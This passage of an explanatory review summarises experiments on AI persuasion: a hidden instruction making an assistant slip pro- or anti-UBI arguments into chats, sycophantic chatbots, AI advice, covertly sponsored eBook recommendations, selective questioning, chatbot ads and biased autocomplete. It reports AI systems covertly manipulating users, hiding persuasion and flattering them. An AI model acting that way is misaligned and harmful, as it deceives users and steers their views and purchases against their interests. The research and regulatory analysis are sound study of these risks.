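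The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, then mention UBI in passing and add "one or two sentences making the case for it", or against it. For instance, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get ordinary advice followed by a remark that a basic income would soften such shocks. The model could do this only once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply looked forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

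Openings to mention UBI were rare, even though the researchers paid people for every week they had at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic questions to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. People whose assistant argued for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose assistant argued against it averaged 1.8.

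| Outcome (95% interval in brackets) | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI, in SD | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift in support for, or opposition to, paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Stealth persuasion may not have had any effect. The attitude shift is statistically significant only on a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. The researchers preregistered that test, but the ordinary two-sided confidence interval just reaches zero. The top of that interval is 0.069 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation, so the experiment is much better evidence that any stealth effect was small than that there was one.

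### Why stealth persuasion did so little

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is averaged over the whole stealth group, including the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI. If the assistant didn't affect those people, the average effect on the others was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 SD.

Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, because some replies mentioned UBI without arguing the assigned side. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). In both calculations, one overt conversation was still more than five times as effective, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap.

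A typical stealth conversation also contained only 54 words about UBI, about a quarter of the 212 in the overt one. Someone who had three stealth conversations would have read roughly 160 words about UBI, which is not far short of 212, but they were spread over several weeks in replies about something else. In an overt conversation, people can also state their objections and the AI can answer them.

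More mentions did not visibly increase the effect. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each one contributed equally, an extra conversation would add about 0.03 SD, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

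Timing favoured the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the stealth messages were weeks old by the time they measured theirs. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, still twice the stricter estimate for stealth persuasion. This comparison is rough because the topics and models differed. Velez and colleagues did not measure how long the overt effect lasted. They had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later but dropped the plan because the first stealth effect was so small.

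A hidden slant can evidently shift attitudes when the conversation is already about the subject, so secrecy itself doesn't seem to explain why the stealth effect on UBI was so small. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The hidden slant shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the stealth effect on UBI. Three weeks later, 0.10 SD remained, and by nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

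A company could create more of those conversations by having its assistant raise political topics unprompted, but users might notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok made the news for bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in chats about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the restrained stealth assistant aroused some suspicion. Compared with the control group, its users rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (each by about 0.1 SD), though they sent about as many messages. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion directly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions after a short message described it as biased against their side.

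### Other topics, longer use and larger numbers

Universal basic income was a favourable topic for stealth persuasion, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer loyalties. A company could instead slant its assistant's answers slightly on many subjects, which would give it far more chances to influence users but also give outside auditors more slanted answers to find.

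People who raise a subject themselves may be easier to reach, as the social media test suggests. Political conversations are a small share of those people have with AI assistants. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At the broader rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 such conversations a year. These are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

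A more determined company might have a larger effect on users' views. The stealth instruction was deliberately mild, and it did not tell the model to relate its case for or against UBI to the user's life, whereas the AI in the stock experiment did relate its case to the user's life. The researchers also didn't train the models to be more persuasive. And participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

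Twelve weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect was building up. If the effect of each mention fades within weeks, new mentions may only replace what has faded, and the total effect could stay small however long a person uses the assistant. The effect could still grow if people come to trust the assistant more. It was larger among people who trusted the assistant before the treatment began (0.060 SD compared with 0.021), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

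Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people. Among 10 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is 100,000 people. The interval in the experiment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which would mean anything from 160,000 of those voters moving away from the intended side to 370,000 moving towards it. To decide a close vote, the shift would also have to last until polling day and not be offset by a rival assistant with equal influence in the other direction.

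An effect that small would be almost impossible for outside observers to detect without a randomised experiment. The lack of visible cases, which Tadepalli describes, is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

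## How AI advice affects decisions

In most persuasion experiments, researchers chose which side the AI would argue for. When people ask an assistant for advice, it usually has no assigned side, but it can still affect their decisions by supplying facts or by agreeing too readily with what they already want to do.

People can like advice, say they followed it, or decide differently because of it, but one doesn't always imply the others. A nurse might rate an assistant's advice to accept a job offer as excellent and report a month later that she followed it, even though she would have taken the job anyway.

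### Liking the advice

People tend to rate advice from AI highly. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on each measure. The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, so people might not prefer AI to a well-informed human adviser.

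The AI's advice may appeal to people partly because it agrees with them. The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them, whether AI or human, also tended to find the adviser less manipulative.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half. People whose chatbot took their side rated its replies 9% higher than the other group did, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

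This could give companies a reason to make assistants more agreeable, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for that. People rated a more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than an ordinary one (by 0.07 points out of 5) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People evidently prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that condemns them, but ordinary chatbots may already agree with them as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, all of which favoured the user's side. None was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot, and the models had not become clearly more sycophantic since 2024.

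Some people like advisers that disagree with them, as long as the advisers share their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. Suppose a mother who puts family first asks whether to take a promotion. One adviser says to turn it down because her children need her time. Another also says to turn it down, but because that leaves her free for a bigger offer. The third says to take it because the money will help her family.

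Participants most often chose the third kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, compared with about 33% expected if people had no preference. However, the researchers inferred the "opposite" decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured it.

People were also more willing to take advice from an adviser than to let it act for them. When Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would use for new tasks, 12% of the choices were for none of them if the adviser would only give advice, compared with 38% if it would act on the person's behalf.

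### Saying they followed it

Many people say they act on what an assistant tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it.

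That figure overstates the advice's effect, because some of those people would have done the same anyway. Someone who already meant to see a doctor counts as having followed advice to see one. Even in the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-point difference doesn't measure the effect on decisions either, because following a tip about gardening is different from following advice about a marriage.

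The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Giving it personal information about the user raised the share of users who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more cautious or to give more specific steps made no reliable difference.

People followed advice on serious matters as well as trivial ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, as did over 60% of those given advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences. Nearly all of the advice seems to have been safe. A filter checked every reply before the user saw it, and the researchers' later review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of replies. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

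Following the advice didn't make people measurably happier. Those who discussed personal problems temporarily had lower well-being than those who discussed hobbies, perhaps because spending 20 minutes on a problem is unpleasant. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between the groups at the follow-up. The advice could still have been useful. One conversation may be too little to change someone's general well-being, and career advice could take far longer than three weeks to help. Everyone also talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

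### Deciding differently

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how AI advice affects decisions by including a group that got no advice. Their thirty tasks included deciding how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger, often with real money at stake. People first said which way they were leaning, and those who got advice talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up across the thirty tasks, each favouring one side. A language model read the conversations and marked which arguments the chatbot had raised, and human raters checked a sample. In one task, people chose how many tables of numbers to search, at 25 cents per table. The arguments there included the hourly pay, which is a reason to search more tables, and boredom, which is a reason to search fewer.

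The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the user's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together, though this slanted advice might have moved them further apart if they had taken it at face value. Without advice, the average gap between them was about 1.03 SD, so the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of it. Each side moved by about the same amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

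The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this convergence. With its advice, the gap was 0.03 SD smaller than with no advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their original leanings, but did not leave them further apart than people who had no advice.

Of 249 researchers surveyed, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. They made these predictions just after the survey drew their attention to sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

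People probably converge because even slanted advice contains useful information. In one task, participants forecast a company's earnings from a formula, and the correct answer was $84,000. A chatbot that applies the formula gives everyone the same figure, whether they were leaning towards a high or low forecast. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts, but not when the conversation was merely longer.

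Decisions don't always improve when AI advice makes them more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement, but their evidence is strongest for tasks with a correct answer. If a generous person and a thrifty one both move towards the middle when deciding how much to give away, neither has necessarily made a better choice. People also became more confident in decisions of this kind, which could be a problem if the advice led them away from what they value.

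### Correcting for a slant

Advice might bring people together because it gives them useful information, but a sycophantic assistant slants that information. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that many users expect the slant and correct for it, and they give a simple mathematical model of how this could work.

Suppose two nurses are considering the same job, and an assistant's own rating of it is 6 out of 10. One nurse is keen and rates the job 9, while the other is reluctant and rates it 3. The assistant shifts its answer 2 points towards what each nurse wants to hear, so it tells the keen nurse 8 and the reluctant nurse 4. If the keen nurse expects the assistant to overstate its rating by 2 points, she subtracts 2 and recovers the true rating of 6. If she expects no slant, she believes the assistant's rating is 8 and is misled by 2 points.

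In the model, users then average the corrected advice with their own view. The table shows the results if both nurses weight the two equally.

| Slant in the advice | Slant the nurses expect | Keen nurse's final rating | Reluctant nurse's final rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 points | None | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
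| 4 points | None | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

Even nurses who expect no slant can end up closer together, because both answers are based on the same assessment. In this model, the advice moves them further apart only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half of their original gap, which here means more than 3 points. The fourth row resembles the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot, whose slant was stronger than people were used to.

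One result supports the model. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less often, as one would expect if experience had taught them how much to discount. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't measure how much slant people expected.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't notice the slant. Participants in the study of quarrels described the sycophantic and critical chatbots as fair or objective about equally often. Users may find it even harder to correct for a slant when they don't know its cause, such as a payment from a seller.

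### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also asked the people who had discussed a quarrel how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the critical one. This may be partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

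The differences were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single AI reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right than the others did, and about 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship.

These results are consistent with the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found. In both studies, people who talked to a more sycophantic chatbot stayed closer to their original position than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. But Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought about the quarrel without AI, so their experiment can't show how much of the difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise and how much because the critical one made them more willing.

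The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, while Cheng and colleagues asked people straight after the conversation what they intended to do. Those intentions may change, since someone who feels entirely in the right that evening might still apologise the next day.

However, sycophancy could do more harm in a quarrel than in a financial decision. In the thirty tasks, the chatbot received a summary of the problem and could often add a fact or a calculation. In a quarrel, it gets only one person's account, so it has less to add. Conlon and Schwardmann found no less convergence in tasks that involved moral or social concerns, but most of those tasks involved strangers and small sums of money. The same assistant might therefore improve someone's estimate of a tax bill but make them less likely to apologise to a friend.

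Ordinary assistants often take the user's side in quarrels. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

### Popular advice that may change nothing

In the lottery experiment, people admired the AI's advice but didn't clearly act on it. Maier and colleagues had 572 participants, including the human advisers, and the decision had real stakes because the researchers would divide the winner's prize as that person had chosen. People who talked to the AI chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

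This is only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect. The results are compatible with AI advice lowering the average amount by up to about £10 or raising it by up to about £1, compared with no advice. AI advice could also have had opposite effects on generous and less generous people, which the averages would not show.

The two kinds of advice may have had such similar results because the advisers recommended similar amounts. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers. Yet when the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, without a user's side of the conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it seems to have adapted its suggestions to what each person was willing to give.

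AI can raise donations when instructed to, as it did in the contest with professional canvassers. The AI in the lottery experiment had no such aim. How much an assistant changes decisions may therefore depend heavily on whether someone has told it to promote a particular choice.

### Advisers that are repeatedly wrong

People can correct for bad advice only if they notice it is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. For example, people had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size.

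Participants answered thirty questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. For the first four, the researchers told the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

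| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on the bad adviser. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). People without feedback did resist some false answers as they came up, but they didn't become more wary of the adviser afterwards. In the first four conversations, when they were confident and the adviser disagreed, it persuaded them 81% of the time with a true answer and 48% of the time with a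 false one.

Even people who recognised a bad adviser often followed it. When given feedback, participants rated an adviser that was always wrong only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still accepted its answer to a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, so the adviser's real influence was smaller than 61% suggests. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, people admired their adviser but may have ignored it. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether advice changes decisions.

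The adviser's explanations seem to have made people more likely to accept its answers. In one experiment, 42% of people accepted its answer after a conversation, but only 17% did after a one-line message that gave the answer without a reason. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar finding about moral advice, which people seldom adopted when the AI justified it badly. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can therefore do harm. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not.

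Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and they might have been more careful with money or health at stake. Ordinary assistants are rarely wrong five times in a row. But people who ask for personal advice seldom get clear feedback. The nurse who takes the job will never see how the other choice would have turned out, so she can't easily learn how much to trust the assistant.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on prediction tasks, such as guessing from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People predicted more accurately with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on the advisers when nearly all of them agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

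Asking more advisers helps when they make different mistakes, but it can't remove a slant they share. If three assistants each overrate the job by 2 points because the nurse sounds keen, their average is also 2 points too high, and their agreement makes that score more convincing. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side, so the nurse might learn more by not revealing which way she is leaning, or by asking one assistant to argue against the move.

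## When the assistant also serves a seller

Like sycophancy, a payment from a seller slants advice, but towards one product rather than towards what the user already wants. Suppose the nurse now works night shifts and asks an assistant to find headphones that will help her sleep during the day. Model A blocks noise better, and model B is more comfortable. The company that runs the assistant earns $10 if she buys B and nothing if she buys A. She thinks she is getting advice, but the company has a financial reason to steer her towards B, even if A would suit her better.

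Human advisers who earn commission also have this conflict of interest, but customers in a shop know whom the salesperson works for. The nurse may have used the same assistant for months to plan meals and write emails, with no seller involved.

### Where an assistant can steer a choice

The company could steer her towards B at five points in the conversation:

1. **Questions.** The assistant asks how much she cares about comfort and never mentions noise.
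2. **Options.** It leaves A out of the results.
3. **Order.** It lists B first.
4. **Descriptions.** It writes a warm paragraph about B and one flat line about A.
5. **Doubts.** When she asks whether B will keep out traffic noise, it reassures her. When she asks about A, it dwells on complaints about the tight headband.

None of these requires a false statement.

### The eBook experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much such steering changes what people choose. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book, but a logistical problem later led the researchers to pay them its price instead.

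The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five language models, which showed its suggestions in a row that people could swipe through.

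| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Top of each results page, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | First in the row; the model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
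| Chat, disclosed persuasion | The same, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, covert persuasion | As for persuasion, plus instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, since the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. The five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had similar effects.

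The researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive model reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time. When the model had instructions to hide its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias.

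The warning and label roughly doubled the detection score, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than with undisclosed persuasion, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the data fit anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1 point, so disclosure may have helped a little. The researchers also recruited the two groups about two weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison. Even so, disclosure clearly left most of the model's influence in place.

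Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label told people which books had a sponsor but not how the model was arguing for them. The models wrote much the same slanted descriptions with or without the label, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Much of the slant came from how the models described the unsponsored books. They added caveats to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, but they rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

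People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticised the alternatives. Personalisation also predicted sponsored choices, but lavish praise did not, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics. The covert version used these tactics less, which statistically accounts for over half of its smaller effect. A company that wants to avoid notice may therefore have to give up some influence.

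The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether the steering left people worse off. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created real conviction. But the software picked sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so people may have ended up with a book that suited them about as well as another. Sponsorship in a real market is unlikely to be random, because a seller with a poor or overpriced product has more reason to pay for promotion.

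When the researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1 point in the search condition. Some people evidently minded the sponsorship, but most of those who had kept their book before kept it again.

### Steering through questions

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a seller could influence a recommendation just by controlling the question asked before it. One language model asked each simulated shopper a question, and a computer program answered using preferences that Li had invented. A separate recommender then chose between two products based on the answer. Unlike the model in the eBook experiment, which knew which books it was supposed to sell, the recommender didn't know which product had a sponsor.

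The nurse's choice of headphones shows how this could work. The scores are adapted from Li's example, and prices are left out. Model A scores 9 out of 10 for blocking noise and 4 for comfort, while Model B scores 4 for blocking noise and 10 for comfort. They tie at 6 for battery life. The nurse cares most about blocking noise, and a colleague of hers cares most about comfort.

| | Nurse | Colleague |
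|---|---|---|
| Weight on noise, comfort and battery | 70%, 20%, 10% | 20%, 70%, 10% |
| Value of A | **7.7** | 5.2 |
| Value of B | 5.4 | **8.4** |
| "Comfort or battery life?" | Comfort | Comfort |
| "Blocking noise or comfort?" | Blocking noise | Comfort |

A is worth 7.7 to the nurse (0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6). If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, both women truthfully answer comfort. An honest recommender then suggests B to both, because B is more comfortable and has the same battery life. B is right for the colleague but leaves the nurse 2.3 points worse off. The assistant could have told them apart by asking the other question. Because the two conversations are identical, nobody could tell from reading them that the nurse got the wrong headphones.

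Li ran 40 cases under three sets of instructions:

- With a neutral instruction to ask about a useful trade-off, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time.
- With a mild commercial instruction, which told the model that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should stay helpful, the figure was again 40%, and not a single choice changed. The model still asked about both of the attributes that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases.
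- With a targeted instruction to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The choice became worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

In this test, the model asked slanted questions only when instructed to, not when it was just told about the money. That is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one questioning model and 40 cases built on the same template. Real shoppers can also volunteer what they want, and the nurse would probably mention noise without being asked.

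The simulation also shows how an audit could miss the problem. An AI judge checked 20 of the targeted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of the choices were clearly worse than the alternative. The judge detected that the question was one-sided only when it assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off. Asking a second, neutral question removed nearly all of the loss, so a suspicious shopper may benefit from asking what the assistant has left out.

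### Advertising in the main assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes how they work. Ads appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, usually below a reply, and carry a label. When several ads fit a conversation, OpenAI ranks them partly by relevance and partly by the advertisers' bids. It judges relevance from the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, can also use past chats and memories. It doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics.

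OpenAI states that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes a separate process in which another language model reads the conversation and proposes ads. By this account, ordinary ChatGPT ads are quite unlike the persuasive chatbot in the eBook experiment, where the same model gave advice and sold products.

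In September 2026, OpenAI started testing a newer format called Sponsored Agents. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes these as labelled chats with a business's own agent that open after a user clicks an ad. The chats are separate from the original conversation, and the user has chosen to talk to a seller, much as they would by walking into a shop. But one group in the eBook experiment also knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, and more than half of that group still chose one of them.

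Google has put ads closer to the advice. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. When AI Mode recommends language apps, for example, an advertiser's app can appear in the list with a "Sponsored" label. Google's Gemini model also writes an explanation of the product to go with the ad. Google calls this explanation independent, but says a related shopping format highlights why the advertiser's product "may be the right choice". In December, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reported that Google was also preparing ads for conversations in the Gemini assistant.

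An ad can also affect a user without changing the answer. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* cites the analyst Kaziukenas, who argues that an ad in the middle of a conversation changes how people read the text around it. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that its early ads had no impact on measures of consumer trust. That may mean the ads didn't annoy people, but it is weak evidence about whether the ads steered them, because in the eBook experiment the people who used the chatbots, including those who were steered, were more satisfied than those who used the search page.

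### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
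- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with other laws. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also distinguish manipulation from open persuasion that respects people's autonomy.

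The covert chatbot in the eBook experiment might well meet the first three conditions. It had instructions to hide what it was doing, and it raised the share of sponsored choices by about 14 points compared with placement alone. It falls short on the fourth condition because a disappointing $7 book is hardly significant harm. The same technique could meet that condition if it were used to sell a high-interest loan or a useless medical treatment. It is less clear whether small losses spread over millions of buyers would count as significant harm.

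Ordinary consumer law doesn't require significant harm. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides its commercial intent in a way that is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The directive also bans undisclosed paid placement in search results in all circumstances. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, including ads whose format misleads people into thinking they are independent content.

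| Practice | Consumer law | EU ban on manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled paid placement in search results | Plainly covered in the EU | Probably not covered |
| Unlabelled persuasion by a chatbot | Very likely covered | Covered only if significant harm is likely |
| False claims about a product | Covered if they could affect the purchase | Covered only if significant harm is likely |
| Labelled persuasion with true but one-sided descriptions | Often lawful | Probably not covered |
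| Selective questions | Unclear | Unclear |

The fourth row is a particular problem for regulators because disclosure can make a practice lawful without making it much less effective. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest measures beyond labels, such as requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals or letting independent auditors inspect an assistant's hidden instructions.

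Selective questioning is even harder to regulate. If the company doesn't tell the nurse about its $10 payment, that omission may be unlawful whatever the assistant asks her. If it discloses the payment, a regulator would have to object to the question about comfort and battery life, which is reasonable to ask someone buying headphones. To show that the company chose the question to sell model B, an investigator would probably need the assistant's instructions, or enough conversations to show that the questions change when the sponsor changes.

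## How writing suggestions affect the writer's opinions

A writing tool that supplies words for a user's message may also change what the user thinks about the subject.

Suppose the nurse's hospital asks its staff whether it should replace eight-hour shifts with twelve-hour ones. She types "I think twelve-hour shifts" and pauses to work out the rest of the sentence. She is about to write about tiredness when grey text appears after the cursor, reading "would give staff more days off". She then considers whether longer shifts would mean more days off, and agrees that they would.

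When a writer pauses, an autocomplete tool shows a language model's continuation of the text, which the writer can accept with a key or dismiss by typing on. A drafting tool writes the whole message, so the writer only has to check it. Many people leave the draft unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited AI-written paragraphs about their own political opinions only 23% of the time.

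### Experiments with slanted suggestions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) began this line of research. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an autocomplete tool that secretly favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose tool favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. A tool critical of social media moved opinions about as far the other way.

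Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested more political subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how they worked. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education, in one of three conditions:

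- Some wrote without help.
- Some saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour standardised testing.
- Some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began, then wrote without autocomplete.

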